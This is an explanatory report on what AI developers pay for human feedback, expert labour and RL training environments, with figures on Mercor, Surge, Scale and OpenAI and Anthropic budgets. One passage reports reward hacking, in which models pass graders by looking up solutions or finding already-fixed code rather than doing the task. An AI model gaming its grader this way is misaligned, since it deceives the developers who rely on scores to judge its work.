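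Kandpal and Raffel were trying to establish what developers owe writers, rather than what developers would choose to pay. They discuss the objection that a programmer who learns something useful from a blog post doesn't owe its author a share of the next pay rise. They also accept that payment on this scale could leave only the richest companies able to train large models, and suggest royalties as an alternative to paying everything in advance. A fairer scheme might pay more for text that improves the model more, but measuring that exactly would mean retraining the model once for each piece of text, with that piece left out, which nobody can afford.

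A developer can copy existing web text, but not a human judgement that nobody has made yet. Someone has to pay a rater to make it, so the cost of the work sets a lower limit on the price. The price of an equally good AI label sets an upper limit. If the rater's work costs $1.30 and an equally good AI label costs 1 cent, no price will suit both sides and the developer will buy the AI label. Human raters can find work only where they offer something that the AI model doesn't.

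### Spending as much on a task as on its compute

The proposal to match data spending to computing power is about RL environments. An RL environment gives a model a task, a setting to act in (such as a copy of a software project), and an automatic grader. The model attempts the task many times and learns from the attempts that pass. People do most of their work before training, designing the task and writing the grader, so a badly made environment can waste a lot of computing power.

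Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, used this to predict what developers would pay. They work for Mechanize, a company that builds and sells such tasks, so it gains if developers accept their argument. They calculated the cost of computing power for one task as follows:

500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

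$480 × 5 training runs = $2,400 per task

The $15 is what xAI charged customers for output from its model Grok 4. The Mechanize team treated it as the income xAI gives up when it uses its computers for training instead. The 64 attempts come from the published training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The 500,000 tokens per attempt were a forecast. In August 2025, Mechanize was seeing about 100,000, and the research group Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing about fivefold a year. At 100,000 tokens, five training runs would cost $480, which is why Erdil and colleagues thought spending much less than $500 on a task was already wasteful.

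They then argued that good tasks and computing power are each worth more when a developer has plenty of the other. A developer who will spend $2,400 running a task saves little by buying a poor one for $100, and may waste the $2,400. They therefore predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their main models.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar argument with lower figures in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), before he knew of Mechanize's. He estimated that the computing power for a hard software task would cost roughly $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. He thought it could be reasonable to spend within a factor of ten of that on the task itself. When a commenter pointed him to Mechanize's post, he agreed with its general direction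 but thought its forecast of average spending was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

Greenblatt gave several reasons. Many training tasks are smaller than those Mechanize had in mind and use fewer tokens. With the mark-up, the price charged to customers could easily be three times what the computing power costs the developer. He also expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing power to train with them, because they can order more computers through an established process but can't quickly find many more people who make good tasks. Dividing $2,400 by three for the mark-up and then by ten gives $80 per task, even before allowing for smaller tasks. He found it more plausible that developers would pay Mechanize's price for some of their best tasks than for a typical one.

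His last reason points to a gap in the original argument. Even if tasks and computing power depend on each other, a developer shouldn't necessarily spend the same amount on both. Suppose a model's performance is proportional to D^a × C^b, where D is spending on tasks and C is spending on computing power. To get the best performance from a fixed budget, the developer should spend a/b dollars on tasks for every dollar it spends on computing power. If a equals b, it should spend equally on both, but if a is a tenth of b, it should spend 10 cents on tasks for every dollar on computing power. Finding a and b requires experiments that vary the quality of tasks, and Mechanize's post reports none.

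The rule also raises the price of a task when training on it becomes less efficient. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a task at the limit of a leading model's abilities could take more than a million tokens per attempt. If the grader only reports pass or fail, the model gets at most one bit of information from each attempt. In Mechanize's calculation, a million tokens per attempt would double the computing cost to $4,800. A developer might do better to buy a task with a more informative grader, or several shorter tasks, than to pay $4,800 for such a long one.

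The price of an ordinary comparison depends on which computing power the developer counts. Fitting a reward model to one comparison costs almost nothing, which would imply a price close to zero. The $20 in the opening example comes from counting the whole training run that relies on the reward model. Counting the whole run seems more sensible because bad judgements can spoil all of it, but halving the number of comparisons would then double the price of each one without making any of them better.

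### Why higher pay may not buy better work

All four rules give an amount of money, but Santy and colleagues argue that money alone doesn't secure good data. They cite experiments in which higher pay increased effort, but they expect it to reduce people's interest in the work. In the preschool drawing experiment, the children who expected a reward also made slightly worse drawings than the others. On this view, the researcher who offered three times the current price in 2022 would have needed to change the work as well as the pay.

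They would change the practice of dividing work into pieces that take seconds. Such pieces are easy to share among many people, but they make the work repetitive and hide its purpose. Hakimi and colleagues found that dividing up a judgement can still be useful. Agreement between their raters was 0.175 in the early trial with one question and 0.49, on a similar statistic, in a later trial with two. Their raters answered both questions about the same comment, so they still saw the whole item.

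Santy and colleagues suggest collecting data through games that people would want to play anyway. In the ESP Game, launched in 2004, players labelled millions of images for fun. However, they report no experiment of their own and know of no game that has kept supplying data for machine learning over a long period. It is hard to design a game that is enjoyable and useful for training, and machine learning researchers rarely know how to do it.

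They also point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where people contribute without pay because they enjoy it or care about the subject. Reddit is an awkward example for human feedback, because the models that Banerjee and colleagues trained on its comment scores got worse. Reddit users often vote for a comment because it is funny or because they happened to see it, neither of which makes it more helpful. The paid raters behind NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 were told to judge helpfulness, and their comparisons trained better models. Interest in the work may make raters more careful, but the developer still has to ask them to judge the quality it wants the model to learn.

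## What AI developers pay for expert feedback in 2025 and 2026

The price of expert feedback depends largely on what the expert could earn elsewhere, so a doctor who corrects a chatbot's medical advice expects something close to a doctor's pay. In 2025 and 2026 developers bought a great deal of this work, mostly through suppliers that recruit the experts and bill for their time or for finished data. Published figures cover hourly pay, prices per task, suppliers' revenue and developers' budgets, which are easy to confuse.

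### From general raters to professionals

Scale AI, which supplied the raters for OpenAI's 2019 project, grew by organising hundreds of thousands of people to label data for self-driving cars, online shops and chatbots. According to *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, Scale needed software engineers when OpenAI, Anthropic and others wanted to teach their chatbots to code, and it asked Brendan Foody, co-founder of the recruitment start-up Mercor, for a thousand.

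Mercor went on to supply AI developers itself. It added lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to its engineers and mathematicians, according to HotNews.ro's *O firmă fondată de 3 studenți care au renunțat la facultate*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report from October 2025. Mercor also benefited when its rival Scale lost business. Kourabi and Patel (2026) explain in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that after Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, several other developers mostly stopped buying from Scale so that Meta wouldn't see the data they wanted most.

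The work has changed along with the people who do it. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports that Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. Only the correction is a judgement of a model's output. Writing the problem may take much longer than correcting the answer, and it gets harder as models improve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who does this work for Surge AI, said he wrote problems that he was convinced models would need two years to solve, but the latest ChatGPT answered them in half an hour.

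### Hourly pay

Most published rates come from advertisements. Dagens PS collected Mercor's advertised rates, the company's stated averages, and workers' accounts. Some higher rates come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

| Kind of figure | Work | Pay per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertised by Mercor | Doctors | $110–250 |
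| Advertised by Mercor | Finance experts | $60–180 |
| Advertised by Mercor | Lawyers | $60–150 |
| Advertised by recruiters | Attorneys | up to $400 |
| Advertised by recruiters | Condensed matter physicists | $170 |
| Advertised by recruiters | Software engineers | up to $120 |
| Average on Mercor's website | All its experts | $111 |
| Average stated by Foody | All its experts | about $125 |
| Mercor's summary of job-site data | AI trainers in general | $31 |
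| Reported by a worker | Italian lawyer at Mercor | from about $80 |
| Reported by workers on LinkedIn | Data labelling | as little as €3 |

The $400 offer to a civil rights attorney is a poor guide to what a typical lawyer receives, since Mercor's own range for lawyers stops at $150. Mercor's averages are more informative than its advertisements, but nobody outside the company has checked them, and the two it has given differ by $14.

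Some experts earn what the advertisements promise. A doctor who had worked for Mercor for a year said the hourly pay matched his pay as a physician. Others say their income depends on whether work is available. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications specialist whose client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. The project's workforce tripled, and her billed hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. She spent much of the remaining time refreshing her screen in case a task appeared.

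Unpaid waiting can greatly reduce what a worker earns per hour. Someone who earns $80 an hour for three hours but waits another nine without pay averages $20 an hour. Bianet also reports that Scale agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid time in queues, and that Surge faces unproven claims of wage theft.

Mercor's own figures suggest that few of its contractors work full time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor has 30,000 contractors and pays them more than $4 million a day in total, or about $133 each. At $111 an hour, $133 covers about 1 hour and 12 minutes of work a day.

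Mercor's contractors receive 60% to 70% of what it bills developers, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which cites Bloomberg. An expert who earns $111 an hour would therefore cost the developer about $159 to $185 an hour. If that expert spent ten minutes on each comparison, as WebGPT's raters did, each comparison would cost about $26 to $31, excluding the developer's own staff costs.

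### What Mercor and Surge take in

Financial documents seen by The Information, a technology news site, show that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about $361 million. About 91% of the half-year total, or roughly $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

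The larger reported figures are run rates, which multiply a recent month's sales by 12. Foody said in the summer that Mercor had reached $2 billion a year, double its rate four months earlier. In November he claimed a rate of $3 billion, although Mercor had not yet received that much in any year. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports that he based the figure on $250 million of gross sales in the latest month.

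The documents allow a rough check on the summer claim. A $2 billion run rate means about $167 million in June. If sales had grown steadily to that level from a $1 billion run rate in February, the half-year total would be about $680 million. Bianet gives the earlier run rate as $760 million instead of $1 billion, which would make the total about $590 million. The actual $614 million is closer to Bianet's version, so the June figure is plausible but the company may have more than doubled in those four months. (Steady growth is an assumption, and a single large contract could upset the calculation.)

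All of these figures are before Mercor pays its contractors. If contractors received 60% to 70% of the half-year revenue, their share would have been $368 million to $430 million.

Surge's revenue is harder to verify. Kourabi and Patel believe it is close to $1 billion a year, and Dagens PS cites a Fast Company report that it has passed $1 billion. Neither account cites financial documents. A third supplier, Snorkel AI, told Reuters that its run rate had risen from roughly $20 million to more than $350 million in a year, according to CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

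Mercor's $3 billion, Surge's $1 billion and Snorkel's $350 million add up to about $4.4 billion a year. This is only a rough indication of the market's size, because the figures come from different months, leave out other suppliers and include customers that don't develop frontier models. They also cover much more than judgements of outputs.

Foody says developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He benefits if people believe this, because he sells that work and has been raising money from investors. He also doesn't specify a price, and a shortage at $111 an hour might disappear at $200. Other accounts suggest that the shortage is far from general, and developers may have too few cardiologists but more communications specialists than they have work for. The founder of a company that builds RL environments said in an interview for Epoch AI that "Finding the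 experts isn't that hard". Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, and Bianet's interviewee saw tasks disappear within seconds.

### Prices for tasks and environments

That founder was one of 18 people whom Barber and Denain interviewed or corresponded with for an Epoch AI article on RL environments. The others worked at environment start-ups, leading AI developers or newer AI developers. Most of the prices came from sellers, but a researcher at a newer developer confirmed the range for individual tasks.

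| What the developer buys | Reported price |
| --- | --- |
| One task | usually $200–2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| A copy of a website to practise on | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A contract for one quarter | often six or seven figures |

The website price comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Kourabi and Patel work. A developer may use one copied website for hundreds of tasks. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each, while a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500. At the usual prices, a $400,000 contract could buy from 200 to 2,000 tasks, so the size of a contract is a poor measure of how much data the developer bought.

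Some of the variation in price comes from exclusivity, which keeps a task from the buyer's competitors but doesn't make it any better for training. Two founders separately told Barber and Denain that a developer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use. A supplier might sell the same task to several developers at $500 each or to one developer for $2,000 to $2,500.

Mechanize had argued that a task that uses $2,400 of computing power should be priced on a similar scale. Most tasks described in these interviews cost less, which fits Greenblatt's expectation that only some of the best would sell for that much.

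Buyers complained most about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a program might instead look up the solution or find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. One founder said preventing this takes many rounds of testing.

Difficulty matters too, because a model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted models to pass at least 2% or 3% of the time. Even at a 2% pass rate, a model given 64 attempts would fail all of them about 27% of the time, and the developer would have paid for those attempts without learning whether the task was possible. An expert can show that it is possible by solving it without seeing the answer.

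Suppliers found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering the standard. A researcher at one of the leading developers complained that many environments were useless because sellers had AI models quickly write copies of websites that were full of bugs. Another researcher worried that contractors might be using language models to do the work, and said that motivating and checking the contractors was the hard part.

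### Why budgets combine environments and human judgements

The price of a task in an RL environment can't be converted into a price per human judgement. When a lawyer compares two contract summaries, the developer gets an opinion about those two only. If the developer instead buys a task with a rubric, it can use the rubric to grade any number of summaries, and nobody knows in advance how many outputs a $1,000 task will be used to grade.

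The same lawyer may do both kinds of work under one contract. Kourabi and Patel describe contractors who design tasks, write reference solutions, set the grading criteria and sometimes grade the AI model's attempts. Mercor and Surge once sold mostly human-labelled data and now sell environments too. Snorkel charges for finished data and environments rather than for hours worked, so its customers' bills may not show how much was spent on experts.

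Developers also do some of the work themselves. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team to avoid suppliers' margins, and xAI has hired AI tutors since it started. These employees' pay may appear under salaries. A budget line called "data" can therefore omit people whose job is to judge outputs, even if it includes environments that contain no judgement of any output.

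### Developers' data budgets beside their compute

Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the year after September 2025, according to a report in The Information cited by Barber and Denain. The figure excludes ordinary human comparisons. At $200 to $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, far more than the 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3.2 model. Anthropic may have spent much less than it discussed, or much of the money may have been for exclusivity and elaborate environments.

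Two forecasts differ on whether OpenAI's data costs will rise or fall. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives $500 million for "this year", falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The Information's 2025 reporting has data costs rising from about $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030, which is 40 times the earlier forecast for the end of the decade. The Information's figures reportedly include both human experts and RL environments.

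The $500 million forecast is older than PC Gamer suggests, and "this year" almost certainly meant 2024. Weinberg (2024), in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, reported the same projected loss in October 2024, and The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*, which covers the same documents, dates their $340 million cash burn to the first half of that year. The two forecasts were therefore about a year apart, and OpenAI evidently changed its mind as it began to buy more environments and expert work. They may also count different things, since "training data" could include licences for published text.

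OpenAI's data costs can be compared with its other spending in the same year. According to TechSpot, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing power for research, including training, cost $4.1 billion in 2025.

| Data cost | Compared with | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI 2024, $0.5 billion forecast | $7.81 billion, all research and development | 6% |
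| OpenAI 2024, $0.5 billion forecast | about $5 billion, research computing | 10% |
| OpenAI 2025, $1 billion forecast | $19.18 billion, all research and development | 5% |
| OpenAI 2025, $1 billion forecast | about $9 billion, research computing | 11% |
| Anthropic, $1 billion discussed for the year from September 2025 | $4.1 billion, research computing in 2025 | 24% |

Each share is the data cost divided by the figure beside it, so OpenAI's 5% is 1 / 19.18. The Anthropic row is the least reliable because most of the period it covers fell in 2026, when Anthropic probably spent more on computing power, and because nobody has confirmed that the company spent the $1 billion.

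OpenAI's data costs are forecasts, while its research and development totals are reported results. If it spent half or twice the forecast on data in 2025, data's share of research and development spending would be 2.6% or 10.4%. Mixing figures from different years causes a similar error. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) gives a forecast of up to $19 billion for training in 2026. Dividing the older $500 million figure by $19 billion gives 2.6%, about a quarter of the 10% for 2024.

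How large data spending looks depends even more on what it is compared with. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, AI-generated data and other research. The amount OpenAI forecast it would spend on data that year was about 6% of its research and development spending but roughly equal to the estimated cost of those final runs.

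Even the $8 billion forecast for data in 2030 would probably be a modest share of OpenAI's training costs. The company has since projected nearly $440 billion of training costs by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder. Spread evenly over five years, that is about $88 billion a year, or 11 times the data forecast. Costs in 2030 would presumably be above that average.

### What a small share and a high rate leave open

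Whether a developer should spend more on data depends on how much the next dollar would improve the model, so spending 5% of its research budget on data isn't necessarily too little. Suppose another $100 million of expert data would raise a model's score by half a point, and another $100 million of computing power would raise it by a full point. The developer should buy computing power, even though data is only 5% of its research budget. If the gains were reversed, it should buy data.

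Data can also be cheap for good reasons. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites, which it can reuse for later models. At $20,000 each, 300 would cost $6 million, well under 1% of its forecast data costs for 2025. But OpenAI pays for computing power again each time it trains on them. Developers may also replace human labels with AI labels, which shifts spending from data to computing power and lowers data's share of costs without reducing the amount of data.

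Not every developer could usefully spend more right away. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that suppliers lack good managers and reliable checks. If so, doubling an order may mostly produce more buggy websites. None of this shows that developers spend enough. Finding that out would require experiments that vary the amount and quality of expert data, and no developer has published one that answers the question for its main models.

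A high hourly rate is equally weak evidence of quality. A lawyer earns more than a typical online rater because clients will pay for legal advice, even when the lawyer is judging whether a birthday message sounds warm. On legal questions, the lawyer may notice a missed deadline that a non-lawyer would overlook. But two professionals can disagree even on these questions, as they did on about one criterion in five in Scale's tests of legal and financial answers.

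Hourly rates don't show which judgement costs more. An expert paid $125 an hour who finds the error in five minutes costs $10.42, about the same as a general rater paid $31 an hour who needs 20 minutes ($10.33). A client can also halve what it pays for each answer, without changing the advertised hourly rate, by halving the time allowed for the task, but the answers will probably be less careful.

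### Whether pay has borne out the 2022 offer

Mercor's average of $111 an hour is about 3.6 times the $31 it gives for AI trainers in general. This ratio does little to confirm the value implied by the researcher who offered three times current spending for better feedback in 2022, because that researcher wanted better pairwise comparisons for an existing project, whereas today's developers are paying different people to do harder work.

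The high pay is for clinical cases, legal rubrics and problems the latest models can't solve, and for people who already had well-paid jobs. In Mercor's summary, simple tasks still pay $12 to $25 an hour, and two of the 2026 studies described earlier paid their online raters £9 and $14. Academic studies aren't a good guide to what OpenAI pays, but they show that people will still judge text for those rates. Developers don't seem to have become willing to pay three times as much for reliable judgement in general, since pay for ordinary comparisons should then have risen as well.

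The growth fits Beth Barnes's 2022 proposal better. As she expected, developers are paying more for data as they spend more on computing power and their models need harder tasks. But she had alignment in mind, whereas Kourabi and Patel report that demand is highest for coding, and Barber and Denain expect growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports. The main buyers are companies trying to make their models more useful at work. Their purchases show that they will pay professional rates for professional tasks, but not whether the alignment researchers interviewed in 2022 would really have paid three times as much for better comparisons.
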